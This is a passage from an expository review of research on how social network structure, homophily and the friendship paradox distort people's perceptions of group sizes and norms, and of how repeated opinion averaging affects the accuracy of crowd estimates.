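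The version based on contacts fitted 53% of individuals better, and the version based on the population fitted 45% better. These individual fits are noisy because each characteristic supplies only seven figures. People whose contacts were more representative of the country gave more accurate population estimates, but the link was loose, with a correlation of only 0.30.

### Three questions in three countries

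Lee and colleagues tested their network model by surveying 101 people in the United States, 99 in Germany and 100 in South Korea. The Americans and Germans answered questions about ten yes-or-no attributes, and the Koreans about seven of them. The attributes included smoking, believing in a god, giving to charity and lacking money for food. For each attribute, people said whether they had it and estimated what share of their contacts and of their country's population had it. National surveys supplied the true population shares.

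Lee and colleagues used the equations of their growing-network model to convert each person's answer about their contacts into a homophily value, h. Among people with h above 0.5, those in the minority tended to overestimate its size and those in the majority tended to underestimate it, as the model predicts. This pattern, called false consensus, was much weaker below 0.5 and sometimes reversed. The ratio of perceived to true size was highest for the smallest minorities. The results were similar in all three countries.

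The model did worst on minorities of less than 20%. Both majority and minority members sometimes overestimated the size of such a group when the model predicted an underestimate. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens because people misreport their contacts at random. Someone with 3% smokers among their contacts can't guess more than 3 points too low but can easily guess 10 too high, so random errors push the average up.

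The survey is weakened as a test because it did not measure homophily separately from perception; h is calculated from respondents' own estimates of their contacts. Someone who gives high percentages to every question, or who guesses their contacts' habits from their beliefs about the country, would produce the same association without any influence from the network. In the Dutch survey, the three-month delay makes a habit of giving high percentages a less likely explanation.

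The samples were also unrepresentative. All respondents came from online panels, and the German sample was 86% men and 61% people 30 or under. Young men's contacts can differ from the national population even when the network as a whole has no perception gap.

### Testing the consensus value

People may also learn from their contacts' contacts, as in repeated averaging. Palermo and colleagues used data from Lee and colleagues' survey to test whether the consensus value predicts average beliefs better than direct contacts alone.

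Take smoking as an example. Let f be the true share of smokers, a the average share of smokers among smokers' contacts, and b the average share among non-smokers' contacts. The two predictions for the average belief are

contacts only = fa + (1 − f)b

consensus = b / (1 − a + b)

The consensus formula is the one derived earlier for two groups. Palermo and colleagues compared both predictions with the average answer people gave about their country, weighting smokers and non-smokers by their true shares of the population.

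The two predictions are often hard to tell apart. Suppose 20% of a population smokes, smokers report that 40% of their contacts smoke, and non-smokers report 20%. The average of these reports, the contacts-only figure, is 24%, and the consensus value is 25%. In a sample of 20 smokers and 80 non-smokers, if individual reports had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would move the contacts-only figure by about 2 points, twice the difference between the two predictions.

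Palermo and colleagues measured the fit with a reduced chi-squared. For each attribute, they squared the difference between prediction and observation, divided it by the combined variance of the two, and averaged the results. If a model is right and the error bars are correct, this average should be about 1. With 27 attributes, it would rarely exceed 1.5 by chance.

| Prediction | All 27 cases | Germany (10) | United States (10) | South Korea (7) |
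|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts only | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Consensus value | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |

The consensus value did better in every country, but both predictions failed. A value of 4.0 means the typical miss was about twice what sampling error would produce. Palermo and colleagues attribute the remaining error to cognitive biases that their model leaves out, and call for larger studies to confirm the ranking.

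The consensus value may not have been closer to people's beliefs. A prediction with wider error bars gets a lower chi-squared for the same misses, and in a homophilic population the consensus formula magnifies sampling error. If the two groups' averages are equally uncertain, Palermo and colleagues' method makes the consensus prediction's error bar 1/(1 − a + b) times as wide as that of the contacts-only prediction, or 25% wider in the smoking example. A combined variance only 20% larger would be enough to lower chi-squared from 4.8 to 4.0.

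The published error formulas also contain mistakes. The variance of an average is the variance of single answers divided by the number of people, but the formula for the average belief divides by the square root of that number, which makes the variance about seven times too large for a group of 50. This could be a misprint, since the paper treats the reports about contacts correctly.

The derivation of another formula gives a negative covariance between the two groups' averages, but the final result uses a positive one, so the two groups' errors add up in full. The averages come from different respondents, so their sampling errors should be independent. If Palermo and colleagues calculated with the formulas as printed, both mistakes made the error bars too wide, and both predictions fit worse than the table shows.

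### Pulling uncertain estimates toward the middle

The main rival explanation does not depend on a social network. In two YouGov polls, Americans estimated that 30% of adults were gay or lesbian, when the true figure was 3%. They also estimated that 29% were bisexual and 21% were transgender, when the true figures were 4% and 0.6%.

Unrepresentative contacts can hardly explain errors this large. The average local perception of a group equals its true share times its members' average visibility weight. Members of a 3% group would therefore need an average weight of 10 to make up 30% of the average person's contacts, and transgender people would need an average weight of 35. The smokers at the centre of the four stars had a weight of only 3, even though that example was built to exaggerate the effect.

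In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue that people overestimate these groups because, when unsure of a percentage, they move their answer toward what they consider a typical size for a group. This can be sensible, since someone who has never met a beekeeper shouldn't conclude that there are none.

The usual form of the model works with log-odds, the logarithm of a share divided by the rest:

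log-odds of the answer = γ × log-odds of the perceived share + (1 − γ) × log-odds of a typical share

Here γ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for people who are less certain. If the typical share is 50%, its log-odds are zero and only γ matters. With γ = 0.26, people who knew the true figures would answer 29%, 30% and 21% for YouGov's three groups, almost exactly what Americans said. A single value of γ therefore accounts for errors ranging from sevenfold to thirty-five-fold, but three small groups are a weak test, particularly as γ was chosen here to fit them.

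Rescaling also reproduces one of the main findings in Lee and colleagues' survey. With γ = 0.5, people would estimate a 10% minority at 25% and a 40% minority at 45%. Perceived size divided by true size is then 2.5 for the smaller group and 1.1 for the larger one, even without homophily. Rescaling also explains why even majority members with few minority contacts sometimes overestimated a small minority.

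The social sampling model combines the two explanations. Its smoothing term pulls every estimate toward an even split, much as rescaling does, and its other term depends on a person's contacts.

Researchers disagree about whether rescaling fully explains why people overestimate the size of minorities. Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that rare people also stand out, so observers notice and remember more of them. In experiments they cite, participants saw sets of faces in which 45% were Black, and on average estimated the share at above 50%. Rescaling toward a typical minority size below 50% can't produce estimates above 50%. When one group made up a quarter of the faces, participants also overestimated its share more if the group was Black than if it was White.

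In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) disputed that social knowledge plays any part, noting that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar accept that rescaling also contributes, but report that a preregistered replication again found the difference between Black and White faces. The participants looked directly at the faces or marbles, so their errors did not depend on whom they knew.

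### Telling the explanations apart

A survey that reports only the average belief about each group can't easily separate these explanations. The next table shows each explanation's prediction for the smoking example, where the true share is 20%. The rescaling prediction assumes γ = 0.5 and a typical share of 50%.

| Explanation | Smokers' estimate | Non-smokers' estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
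| Contacts only | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| Consensus after repeated averaging | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Rescaling of the true share | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Rescaling of the share among contacts | 45% | 33% | 36% |

All four averages are too high, but the difference between smokers and non-smokers is more informative. That difference would be zero at full consensus. It would also be zero if everyone rescaled the same correct figure, unless one group was more uncertain than the other. The differences between groups in the Dutch and three-country surveys therefore count against either explanation being complete.

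Repeated averaging could still have begun without finishing. In the example, the two groups' estimates would be 20 points apart after one round and 4 points apart after two. Palermo and colleagues tested only the average across both groups, although the survey collected an estimate from each person and could have shown how far apart smokers' and non-smokers' estimates were.

The same data would also allow a direct test of rescaling. Palermo and colleagues transformed all their figures before comparing them, and for shares their transformation is exactly half the log-odds, a scale on which rescaling is a straight line. Fitting a line that predicts the perceived share from the share among contacts would show how much of the misfit comes from a general pull toward the middle. Adding the true share as a second predictor would show whether contacts explain anything beyond what people know about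 the country from other sources.

Comparing equally common traits would give a cleaner test. Suppose two traits each occur in 20% of a population, but people with the first have many contacts and people with the second have few. If people's estimates are just a rescaling of the true share, they will be the same for both traits. If people rely on their contacts, the first trait will seem more common than the second, even if rescaling makes both look too common. Researchers would have to choose pairs of traits about which people were equally uncertain.

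It would also help to ask respondents how sure they are of their answers. Rescaling implies that less certain people will give figures closer to the middle, whoever their contacts are. A confident person with unrepresentative contacts should instead make an error that reflects those contacts.

Even a large survey of this kind would not show whether people's contacts influence their beliefs or their beliefs influence which contacts they report. People who believe that smoking is common may look for smokers among their friends, or remember more of them when an interviewer asks. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding which contacts each person sees.

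## Experiments on whether people correct for unrepresentative contacts

Experimenters can give people all the information they need to correct for unrepresentative contacts. If people still treat their contacts as typical, a lack of information can't be the reason.

### How a misjudged norm changes behaviour

Mistaken beliefs about what is normal can change what people do. Jackson (2017), in *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms*, modelled activities that people want to do more of when others do, such as drinking or studying. In his model, a person with k contacts chooses the amount

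x = (θ + a × k × the amount they expect of others) / c

where θ is the person's taste for the activity, a is the strength of social influence and c is the cost. Well-connected people do more because influence grows with the number of contacts. If people take their contacts as the norm, they see too many well-connected people, expect too much of others and do more themselves. Their own contacts then see more of the activity and respond in turn.

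Suppose θ and c are 1 and a is 0.2 for everyone, in a large random network with the same mix of degrees as the six-person network. The mean degree is then 2 and the mean degree of contacts is 2.5. If people know the true average, they settle on an average amount of 1.67. If they estimate the average from their contacts, it rises to 1.8, but they believe it is 2. Even people with a single contact do more, 1.4 instead of 1.33.

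Jackson proved that everyone does more of an activity whenever people differ in how many contacts they have and their taste for the activity is unrelated to that number. The increase is larger if people who like the activity also seek out more contacts. It can benefit everyone if the activity helps others, as studying may, but it does harm if the activity hurts others enough.

Jackson cites a survey of more than 72,000 American students, in which over 70% overestimated by at least one drink how much a typical student at their college drank on a social occasion. This fits the theory, but students may also have under-reported their own drinking. He also cites a voting experiment by Kearns and colleagues, in which 36 people earned money only if they all chose the same colour. In 27 runs, a minority who preferred one colour held the best-connected positions. The groups agreed in 24 of these runs,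 always on the minority's colour. But it was sensible for people to follow their contacts to reach agreement, so the result doesn't show that anyone misjudged the population.

### A game with a known network

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026), in *The friendship paradox*, tested directly whether people correct for unrepresentative contacts. Their 320 participants played in groups of 20, in one of two networks where everyone had between one and four contacts. All players had a diagram of their whole network. In each round, they chose a number from 0 to 30 and earned

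30 − | own number − (average of the other 19 numbers + reference value) / 2 |

The reference value was 0, 10, 20 or 30 for players with one, two, three or four contacts. A player's best choice was halfway between their reference value and the others' average, so players with more contacts had a reason to choose higher numbers.

In half of the groups, players saw what all 19 other players had chosen in the previous round. In the other half, they saw only their direct contacts' choices, although their earnings still depended on all 19. Everyone had 90 seconds per round and a calculator for averages and payoffs.

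A player with local information could correct for the skew. Suppose a player with two contacts chose 12, and those contacts, who have three and four contacts, chose 17 and 22. Each extra contact seems to raise a player's choice by 5, so players with one contact probably chose about 7. In the sparser network, eight of the other players have one contact, five have two, four have three and two have four. Their average choice is about 12, which makes 11 the player's best choice. A player who assumed the two contacts' average of 19.5 was typical would choose 14.75.

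The game lasted 30 rounds, in three phases of ten. The next table shows average choices in the first and last phases, with p-values from one-tailed tests.

| Contacts | Phase 1: local information | Phase 1: full information | p | Phase 3: local information | Phase 3: full information | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.71 | 7.46 | 0.042 | 8.82 | 7.02 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 13.77 | 12.05 | 0.007 | 13.37 | 11.83 | 0.052 |
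| 3 | 18.23 | 16.55 | 0.052 | 18.64 | 16.92 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 23.09 | 21.25 | 0.002 | 23.57 | 22.05 | 0.019 |

Players with local information chose higher numbers at every degree and in every phase. The differences were nearly as large as if players had not corrected at all. If all players treated their contacts as typical, the average choice in either network would eventually be 2.6 higher than if they all knew the true average. In the last five rounds of phase 1, the actual difference was 2.2 in the sparser network and 2.5 in the denser one.

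Charness and colleagues also compared each choice with the best response to the previous round. In phase 1, players with local information chose numbers that were on average 0.12 below the best response to their contacts and 1.09 above the best response to the whole population. The two best responses were 1.21 apart, so the average choice was only a tenth of the way from the best response to contacts to the best response to the population. Players with full information chose numbers that were on average only 0.03 above the best response to the population.

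Local information also made players with the same payoff rule behave less alike. Among players with one contact, the standard deviation of choices in phase 2 was 4.4 with local information and 1.8 with full information. Reliance on contacts would produce this difference, since a player whose only contact is well connected sees higher numbers than one whose contact is not.

### Changing positions

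In phase 2, half of the players moved to a position with a different number of contacts, and in phase 3 they moved back. They could have learned from the move that what they saw depended on their position in the network.

The error changed little over the three phases. In phase 1, the movers with local information chose numbers 1.15 above the best response to a corrected estimate like the one in the example. The excess was 0.88 in phase 2 and 0.98 in phase 3. Among players who stayed in place, it was 0.80, 0.91 and 0.93 in the same phases. None of the changes between phases was statistically significant. The experiment had too few sessions to rule out a small improvement, but most of the error clearly remained after 30 rounds.

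Players may have had too little reason to look for a better method. Only one randomly drawn round counted for payment, at €2 for every 3 points. Choosing a number 1.09 too high cost a player about 73 cents if that round was drawn, while players earned about €29 on average.

### How far the result reaches

Players within a session influence one another, so the 320 participants provide only eight independent observations for each type of information. Charness and colleagues used one-tailed tests because they had registered the direction of the effect in advance. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and in phase 1 only the differences for players with two or four contacts would be significant at the 5% level. The effect goes in the same direction across phases and numbers of contacts, which is reassuring, but these comparisons come from the same sessions, so they aren't separate confirmations.

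The experiment used the reference values to create the link between degree and behaviour, so it tests whether people correct for such a link, not whether popular people drink or study more. In most real networks, people know much less about who is tied to whom than the players did, which should make correction harder. But they may have polls or news reports about the population, which the players did not have.

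Charness and colleagues inferred players' beliefs from their choices instead of asking them to estimate the average, because the question itself might have made players think about whether their contacts were typical. Players with little information might have assumed an average near the middle of the scale, 15. That could explain higher choices in the sparser network, where the average with full information was about 11.5 in phase 1, but not in the denser network, where that average was already close to 16.

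Players who scored higher on a short test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, came closer to the corrected best response. Charness and colleagues suggest that reflective people are better at reducing the bias. But the score predicted accuracy about three times as strongly among players with full information, who had nothing to correct, so high scorers may just play more carefully.

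### A smaller network

In an earlier experiment with 216 people, Charness and colleagues found much less bias. Each group had nine players, three with four contacts each and six with one. Players with one contact saw only a well-connected player, so their view was very skewed. The best responses followed the same rule as in the larger game.

| Version | Average choice with one contact | Average choice with four contacts |
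|---|---|---|
| Full information | 6.33 | 20.70 |
| Local information | 7.57 | 21.01 |
| Local information, network hidden | 7.06 | 22.56 |
| Local information, payoff based on contacts only | 9.62 | 21.06 |

The differences between local and full information were small and not statistically significant when players knew the network. In the last version, where the contacts' average was the right one to use, players with one contact chose 9.62, compared with 7.57 when everyone's choices counted. This suggests that they understood the difference and corrected substantially for it. It also makes it less likely that players in the larger game misunderstood which average mattered.

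When the network and the other players' payoff rules were hidden, only players with four contacts chose significantly different numbers than under full information. Their average of 22.56 was even higher than in the version that rewarded following contacts, so the bias may not be the whole explanation. Players with one contact did not choose higher numbers when the network was hidden.

Charness and colleagues conclude that the bias matters most in complex, irregular networks. But the smaller experiment also had shorter rounds and a payoff rule that penalized small errors less, so the network's size and shape may not explain all of the difference in results.

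### Ignoring what is out of sight

Economists call the failure to allow for how information was selected "selection neglect". Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied it without a network. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule, so those who had guessed "above" could count each hidden number as 70, the average of the three low values.

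In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two other numbers were hidden. The four visible numbers average 130, but counting each hidden number as 70 brings the average down to 110. These participants' median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers.

Across all tasks, the selection moved estimates on average about halfway from the correct answer to the visible average, but most people did not go halfway. Among participants who used a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers. In the 20-person game, too, a few players could have corrected well even though the average correction was small.

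Most participants could make the correction. When Enke asked directly for the expected average of numbers above or below 100, nearly 80% answered correctly. Many also ignored hidden numbers when the computer had left them out at random, so that there was no selection to correct for. Enke concludes that people often don't think of the missing numbers.

Enke found that participants neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average. Every hidden number was a 70 in both versions of the task, so the correction was equally easy, but the visible numbers were all 130 in one version and a mixture such as 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the other. Distraction by the arithmetic could also help explain why players did worse in the 20-person networks than in the nine-person one.

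Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce the neglect, much as experience did not help the network players. But a hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means ignoring those numbers completely. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes.

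Jackson describes a campaign at Northern Illinois University that told students how common binge drinking actually was, after a conventional campaign about the dangers of alcohol had brought no improvement. The share of students who thought binge drinking was the norm fell from 69% to 51%, and the share who reported doing it fell from 43% to 34%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to these declines, and students may have become less willing to admit to drinking.

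### Neglecting homophily

Homophily can also distort behaviour if people ignore it. *Dispersed Behavior and Perceptions in Assortative Societies* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2022) analyses people who mostly meet others like themselves but believe they meet a representative sample. The paper calls this error assortativity neglect.

One example is spending on education. Suppose that a family's best spending, in suitable units, equals its income plus half of the average spending in society, and that the incomes of families who meet have a correlation of 0.5. If everyone knows the true average, a family with an income 3 units above the mean spends 3 units more than average, and a family 3 units below the mean spends 3 units less. If everyone assumes that their contacts' average spending is society's average, both gaps grow to 4 units, because rich families see high spending, poor families see low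 spending, and each group thinks what it sees is normal.

Average spending stays the same, unlike in Jackson's model, because no income group has more contacts than another. Frick and colleagues proved that this holds for any distribution of incomes and any degree of homophily in their model, as long as people want to spend more when others do. If they want to spend less when others spend more, the neglect can narrow the differences between rich and poor.

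The error can persist because nothing people see contradicts it. Frick and colleagues proved that people in their model can always find an income distribution that explains their contacts' spending, though it is usually the wrong one. In the example, every family overestimates the variance of incomes by a third, because it attributes all differences in spending to income and overlooks the different norms that families see. If the correlation between contacts' incomes is 0.9 instead of 0.5, families underestimate the variance by 37%, because their contacts are too similar. In the model, people neglect homophily completely, whereas many of Enke's participants corrected fully for a simpler kind of selection.

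## Averaging noisy estimates of an outside fact

If popular people guess the weight of an ox no higher or lower on average than others do, their extra influence doesn't bias the group's answer. But it makes the answer less reliable, because a few people's random errors count for more.

### The effective size of a crowd

Suppose every starting guess equals the truth plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors are independent of one another and of people's positions in the network. If the group talks until it agrees, the consensus value is the sum of all starting guesses, each multiplied by that person's influence weight, s. The influence weights add up to 1, so the expected consensus is the truth. Its variance is

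variance of the consensus = σ² × Σs²

A plain average of n guesses has a variance of σ²/n. The consensus is therefore as accurate as a plain average of 1/Σs² guesses, which is the effective crowd size. With mutual ties and equal weights, a person's influence weight is their degree divided by the sum of all degrees, so

effective crowd size = (Σk)² / Σk²

The effective number of independent guesses is 12²/30, or 4.8, for the six-person network. For 1,000 people, of whom 10 have 200 contacts each and 990 have 5 each, it is 6,950²/424,750, or about 114. If single guesses have a standard deviation of 62 lb, as in Galton's contest, the standard error is 2.0 lb for the plain average of the 1,000 guesses and 5.8 lb for the consensus.

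The friendship paradox measures the same loss. Since Σk²/Σk is the mean degree of contacts,

effective crowd size = n × mean degree / mean degree of contacts

In a network with Facebook's 2011 averages, the effective crowd would be 190/635, or 30%, as large as the actual one. With the averages from the Honduran villages, it would be about 77% as large.

Talking still helps individuals. D starts with one guess and ends with a consensus figure as accurate as the average of 4.8 independent guesses. That is less accurate than the average of all six guesses collected before anyone spoke. Averaging the six people's figures after a single round of conversation would be worse still, equivalent to only 3.9 guesses. If people count themselves as one more contact, the consensus is equivalent to 5.4 guesses.

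### When a growing society reaches the truth

In their 2010 paper, Golub and Jackson asked when these errors disappear in a large population. They considered a sequence of ever larger networks and assumed that repeated averaging converges in each one. The starting guesses are independent, have the truth as their mean, and lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Their variances may differ but never fall below some positive minimum. Golub and Jackson proved that everyone's final opinion gets arbitrarily close to the truth, with probability approaching 1, if and only if the largest influence weight in the network goes to zero as the networks grow.

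The proof compares Σs² with the largest weight, s₁. Since no weight exceeds s₁ and the weights add up to 1, Σs² is at most s₁. A guess between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the consensus is at most s₁/4. If s₁ goes to zero, so does the variance, and large misses become very unlikely. Conversely, the most influential person's error contributes s₁² times its variance, and other people's independent errors can only add to that, so the variance of the consensus doesn't go to zero unless s₁ does.

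Only this second half needs the assumption of a minimum variance, because without it a society could reach the truth by following a leader who already knew it.

When all guesses are equally accurate, the same inequalities imply that the effective crowd size is between 1/s₁ and 1/s₁². With mutual ties and equal weights, the theorem's condition is that the largest degree becomes negligible compared with the sum of all degrees. The next table applies this condition to the network of 1,000 people as it grows to a million.

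| Network | People | Largest influence weight | Effective crowd size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people with 200 contacts, the rest with 5 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 114 |
| 10,000 people with 200 contacts, the rest with 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 114,000 |
| 10 people with 200,000 contacts, the rest with 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.029 | 122 |
| A star whose members also count themselves | 1,000,000 | 0.333 | 9 |

If the number of popular people grows with the population, the consensus approaches the truth, although it is always only as accurate as an average of just over a tenth of the guesses. If instead the same ten people are each connected to a fifth of the population as it grows, multiplying the number of guesses by a thousand improves the consensus only as much as adding nine independent guesses would. In the star network, the consensus of a million people is no more accurate than the average of nine independent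 guesses.

A group that agrees quickly isn't necessarily accurate. If everyone copies one person, they agree at once, but their consensus is only as accurate as that person's guess.

### Groups that receive too much attention

When people give contacts unequal weight, or listen to people who don't listen back, degree no longer determines influence. Golub and Jackson instead look for prominent groups, which are small groups that everyone else listens to at least a little, directly or through others.

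Suppose that after some number of rounds, everyone outside a group gives at least a share α of their weight to the starting opinions of its members. The group's total influence, S, must then be at least α times the influence of everyone else, which is 1 − S. Therefore

S ≥ α / (1 + α)

If everybody gives at least 10% of their weight to the same five commentators, the five together have at least 1/11 of the total influence. Even if they share it equally, the effective crowd size can't exceed 5 × 11², or 605, however large the population is. Golub and Jackson prove that a society cannot converge to the truth if it has a prominent group whose size stays bounded while α stays above some positive number. In the short version of their paper, the converse also holds for networks in which attention can pass from anyone to anyone else, directly or through intermediaries. If such a society fails to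 converge to the truth, it has a group of this kind, although the group may become prominent only after many rounds.

In one example, a leader has any number of followers. Each follower gives a share a of their weight to the leader and keeps the rest, while the leader gives a share δ to all the followers combined. The leader's influence on the consensus is a/(a + δ). If both shares are 10%, the leader accounts for half of the consensus. The same is true if both are 1%, because the leader's influence depends only on the ratio of the two shares.

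In another example, people stand in a line, and each gives three quarters of their weight to the person in front and one quarter to the person behind, except that the first person, with nobody in front, keeps the three quarters. Influence then falls by a factor of three from each place to the next. The first person has two thirds of all influence, although nobody has more than two listeners. Even in a very long line, the group's final estimate is no more accurate than a plain average of two people's guesses.

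Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together rule out such failures. The first, balance, requires that the ratio of the weight a small group receives from outsiders to the weight it gives them stay bounded as the population grows. This must hold for all groups up to some size, which must itself grow without limit but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The second, minimal out-dispersion, requires any sufficiently large finite group to give at least some fixed weight to any part of society that includes almost everyone. The line meets the first condition but not the second, because the people at the front ignore nearly everybody. Golub and Jackson acknowledge that both conditions can be hard to check.

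### When errors depend on position

The consensus becomes biased again if influential people tend to make the same error. Let b be the expected error of a person's starting guess. With mutual ties and equal weights,

expected error of the consensus = mean of b + Cov(k, b) / mean degree

This is the formula for a population trait, with b in place of the trait. Suppose the ten popular people in the network of 1,000 are cattle breeders who overestimate by 30 lb on average, while everyone else is right on average. The plain average is then expected to be 0.3 lb too high, and the consensus 8.6 lb too high. Adding people doesn't reduce the expected error in the consensus if breeders keep the same share of all contacts.

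Popular people may instead be better informed, in which case their extra influence can make the consensus more accurate. A weighted average of independent, unbiased guesses has the lowest variance when each guess's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. Each of the ten popular people has 40 times as much influence as anyone else, which is ideal if their errors have 1/40 of the variance, or a standard deviation of 9.8 lb instead of 62 lb. The standard error of the consensus is then 1.7 lb, compared with 2.0 lb for the plain average. The consensus is more accurate than the plain average only if the popular people's standard deviation is below about 15 lb, so being slightly better informed would not be enough.

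### Counting the same guess twice

In the first round, if errors are independent and normally distributed and people have no other information, the best estimate from several guesses is their average, weighted by accuracy. The mistake of double counting, described earlier, begins in the second round. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls the failure to allow for this repetition persuasion bias. It makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as on their accuracy.

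According to Golub and Jackson, DeMarzo and colleagues also proved that repeated averaging makes the best use of a fixed population's guesses only if the weights satisfy an exact condition. When guesses are equally accurate, ties are mutual and each person's weights are equal, the condition is that everyone has the same number of contacts.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner, who draws every valid inference from what they hear, would count each guess once. In the six-person network, D could do this despite hearing only from A, provided D knows the network and knows that everyone follows the averaging rule.

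- A's first figure is A's own guess.
- A's second figure is the average of the guesses of B, C, D and E. D subtracts their own guess and learns the sum of the other three.
- From A's third figure, D can work out the sum of the guesses of B, C and F.
- From A's fourth figure, D can work out E's guess plus half the sum of B's and C's.

These facts determine E's guess, F's guess and the sum of B's and C's guesses. D can now calculate the plain average of all six guesses, which is more accurate than the consensus the others will reach. D got all the information from A's figures, but had to know who talks to whom and how they form their opinions.

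The task is harder if everyone reasons this way, because each person must then interpret estimates that already include other people's inferences. In *Consensus and Disagreement*, Banerjee and Compte (2022) report that Bayesian models generally predict consensus and accurate learning in large networks under fairly weak conditions. But they doubt that people could consider every path each piece of information might have taken to reach them.

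### When most people start with no opinion

The theorem assumes that everyone begins with a guess. On a new product or an obscure financial risk, most people may have no opinion until they hear one. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, changed the averaging rule to allow for this. Under their rule, people without an opinion stay silent until a contact has one, then adopt the average of the opinions among their contacts. After that, they average as usual, including their own current opinion.

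If g people start with independent, equally accurate guesses, each with variance σ², the variance of the consensus lies between σ²/g and σ². A guess's weight in the consensus is roughly the share of people who hear it before any other guess, counting each person in proportion to their number of contacts. Popularity therefore matters less than having contacts who spread one's guess.

Suppose only D and F start with guesses in the six-person network. Both have one contact, so they would have equal influence if everyone had started with a guess. But D's contact, A, passes D's guess on to B and C, while F's contact, E, can pass F's guess on only to A. D's guess gets 69% of the weight and F's gets 31%, so together they are worth only 1.8 equally weighted guesses.

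The loss can be almost total even when nobody has many contacts. A draft of the same work, *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2016), describes a branching tree inside a large ring, with evenly spaced ties linking the tips of the tree to the ring. Nobody has more than three contacts, so the network satisfies Golub and Jackson's condition. But if a fixed number of randomly chosen people start with guesses, almost all the weight falls on a single guess as the network grows.

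Nearly everyone is on the ring, so the starting guesses are probably there too. The guess closest to a tie reaches the tree first, spreads across it quickly and comes out all around the ring before the others have spread far. Each new layer of the tree adds only two steps to the crossing but makes the stretches of ring between ties 50% longer.

Real village networks seem to do much better. Banerjee and colleagues simulated their rule on the networks of 75 Indian villages and found an average information loss of 22.4%, so ten starting guesses would be about as informative as 7.8. The loss rose to 34.4% when the people with guesses were clustered in one part of the village. Because the opinions were simulated, these figures show how much information would be lost if villagers followed the rule.

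### Chance meetings

Repeated averaging also assumes that everyone hears all their contacts in every round. In *Naïve learning in social networks with random communication*, Huang, Heidergott and Lindner (2019) let chance determine who listens to whom in each round, while keeping the average pattern of attention fixed. Early conversations then matter most because opinions converge as people talk. Someone whom many people happen to hear at the start can have a large influence, even if the average network favours nobody. Huang and colleagues conclude that a large society almost always misses the truth.

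That conclusion is too general. If two randomly chosen people meet in each round, three ways of responding give very different results, even though everyone has the same influence on average in all three.

| What happens when two people meet | Effective crowd size for n people |
|---|---|
| Both move to the midpoint of their opinions | n |
| One of them, chosen at random, moves to the midpoint | (n + 1)/2 |
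| One of them, chosen at random, copies the other | 1 |

In the first case, a meeting never changes the sum of all opinions, so the order of meetings doesn't matter. In the second, chance has about the same effect as discarding half of the guesses, but the group's estimate still approaches the truth as the group grows. Random communication does the most harm in the third case, where people give up their own opinion completely and the group ends up with one person's guess.

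### Mishearing and holding on to one's first guess

Banerjee and Compte study people who choose how to average. Each person picks an updating speed, r, and a weight, m, for their own first guess:

new opinion = (1 − r) × old opinion + r × [m × own first guess + (1 − m) × average heard from contacts]

They choose these once, for use on many questions, to make their long-run opinion as accurate as possible on average. DeGroot averaging is the case where m is zero.

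If people hear each other perfectly, everyone chooses an m of zero and the group uses its information as well as possible. They do this by adjusting how fast they update, since influence is proportional to k/r when ties are mutual and contacts have equal weight. In the network of 1,000, the ten popular people would need to update 40 times as fast as the others to give every guess the same weight.

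This result fails if errors in transmission persist, even small ones. Suppose A, in the six-person network, always hears the average of other people's figures as 1 lb higher than it is. Under plain averaging, A has a third of the influence, so the degree-weighted mean rises by a third of a pound every round. After 30 rounds it is 10 lb too high, and it keeps rising. Banerjee and Compte prove that under DeGroot averaging, almost any set of persistent errors makes opinions drift without limit.

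Keeping some weight on first guesses stops the drift, even if only one person in a connected network does it, but it also means that people never fully agree. For two people whose persistent hearing errors have a standard deviation 1% as large as that of their first guesses, Banerjee and Compte's equations give a weight m of about 0.06 when each chooses for themselves, while 0.13 would be best for the pair. People put too little weight on their first guesses because they ignore the benefit to others, who would receive more independent information and less accumulated error.

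Banerjee and Compte show that keeping some weight on first guesses also prevents the order in which people speak from affecting their long-run opinions. Their model assumes that people settle on good rules through experience, but they offer no data on whether people do.

### Hostile ties and shared errors

*Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* uses negative weights to represent people moving away from the opinions of those they dislike. If everyone still converges to the same value, the consensus is unbiased, but some people may have negative influence on it. In one three-person example, the influence weights are −0.12, 0.78 and 0.34. When the first person's error variance is 6 and the others' is 1, the consensus has a variance of 0.80, slightly below the plain average's 0.89. Hostility helps here because the group discounts its least accurate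 member. If all three had an error variance of 1, the consensus would have a variance of 0.73, compared with 0.33 for the plain average.

A network can also split into two hostile camps that settle on opposite values. In another example, the truth is 5, but one person is expected to end at −1.96 and the other two at +1.96. The variance of the group's average falls from 1.44 to about 0.10, so the average becomes more predictable while moving far from the truth. The model treats zero as a neutral point between the camps, which makes sense for attitudes for or against something but makes little sense for a quantity like the weight of an ox.

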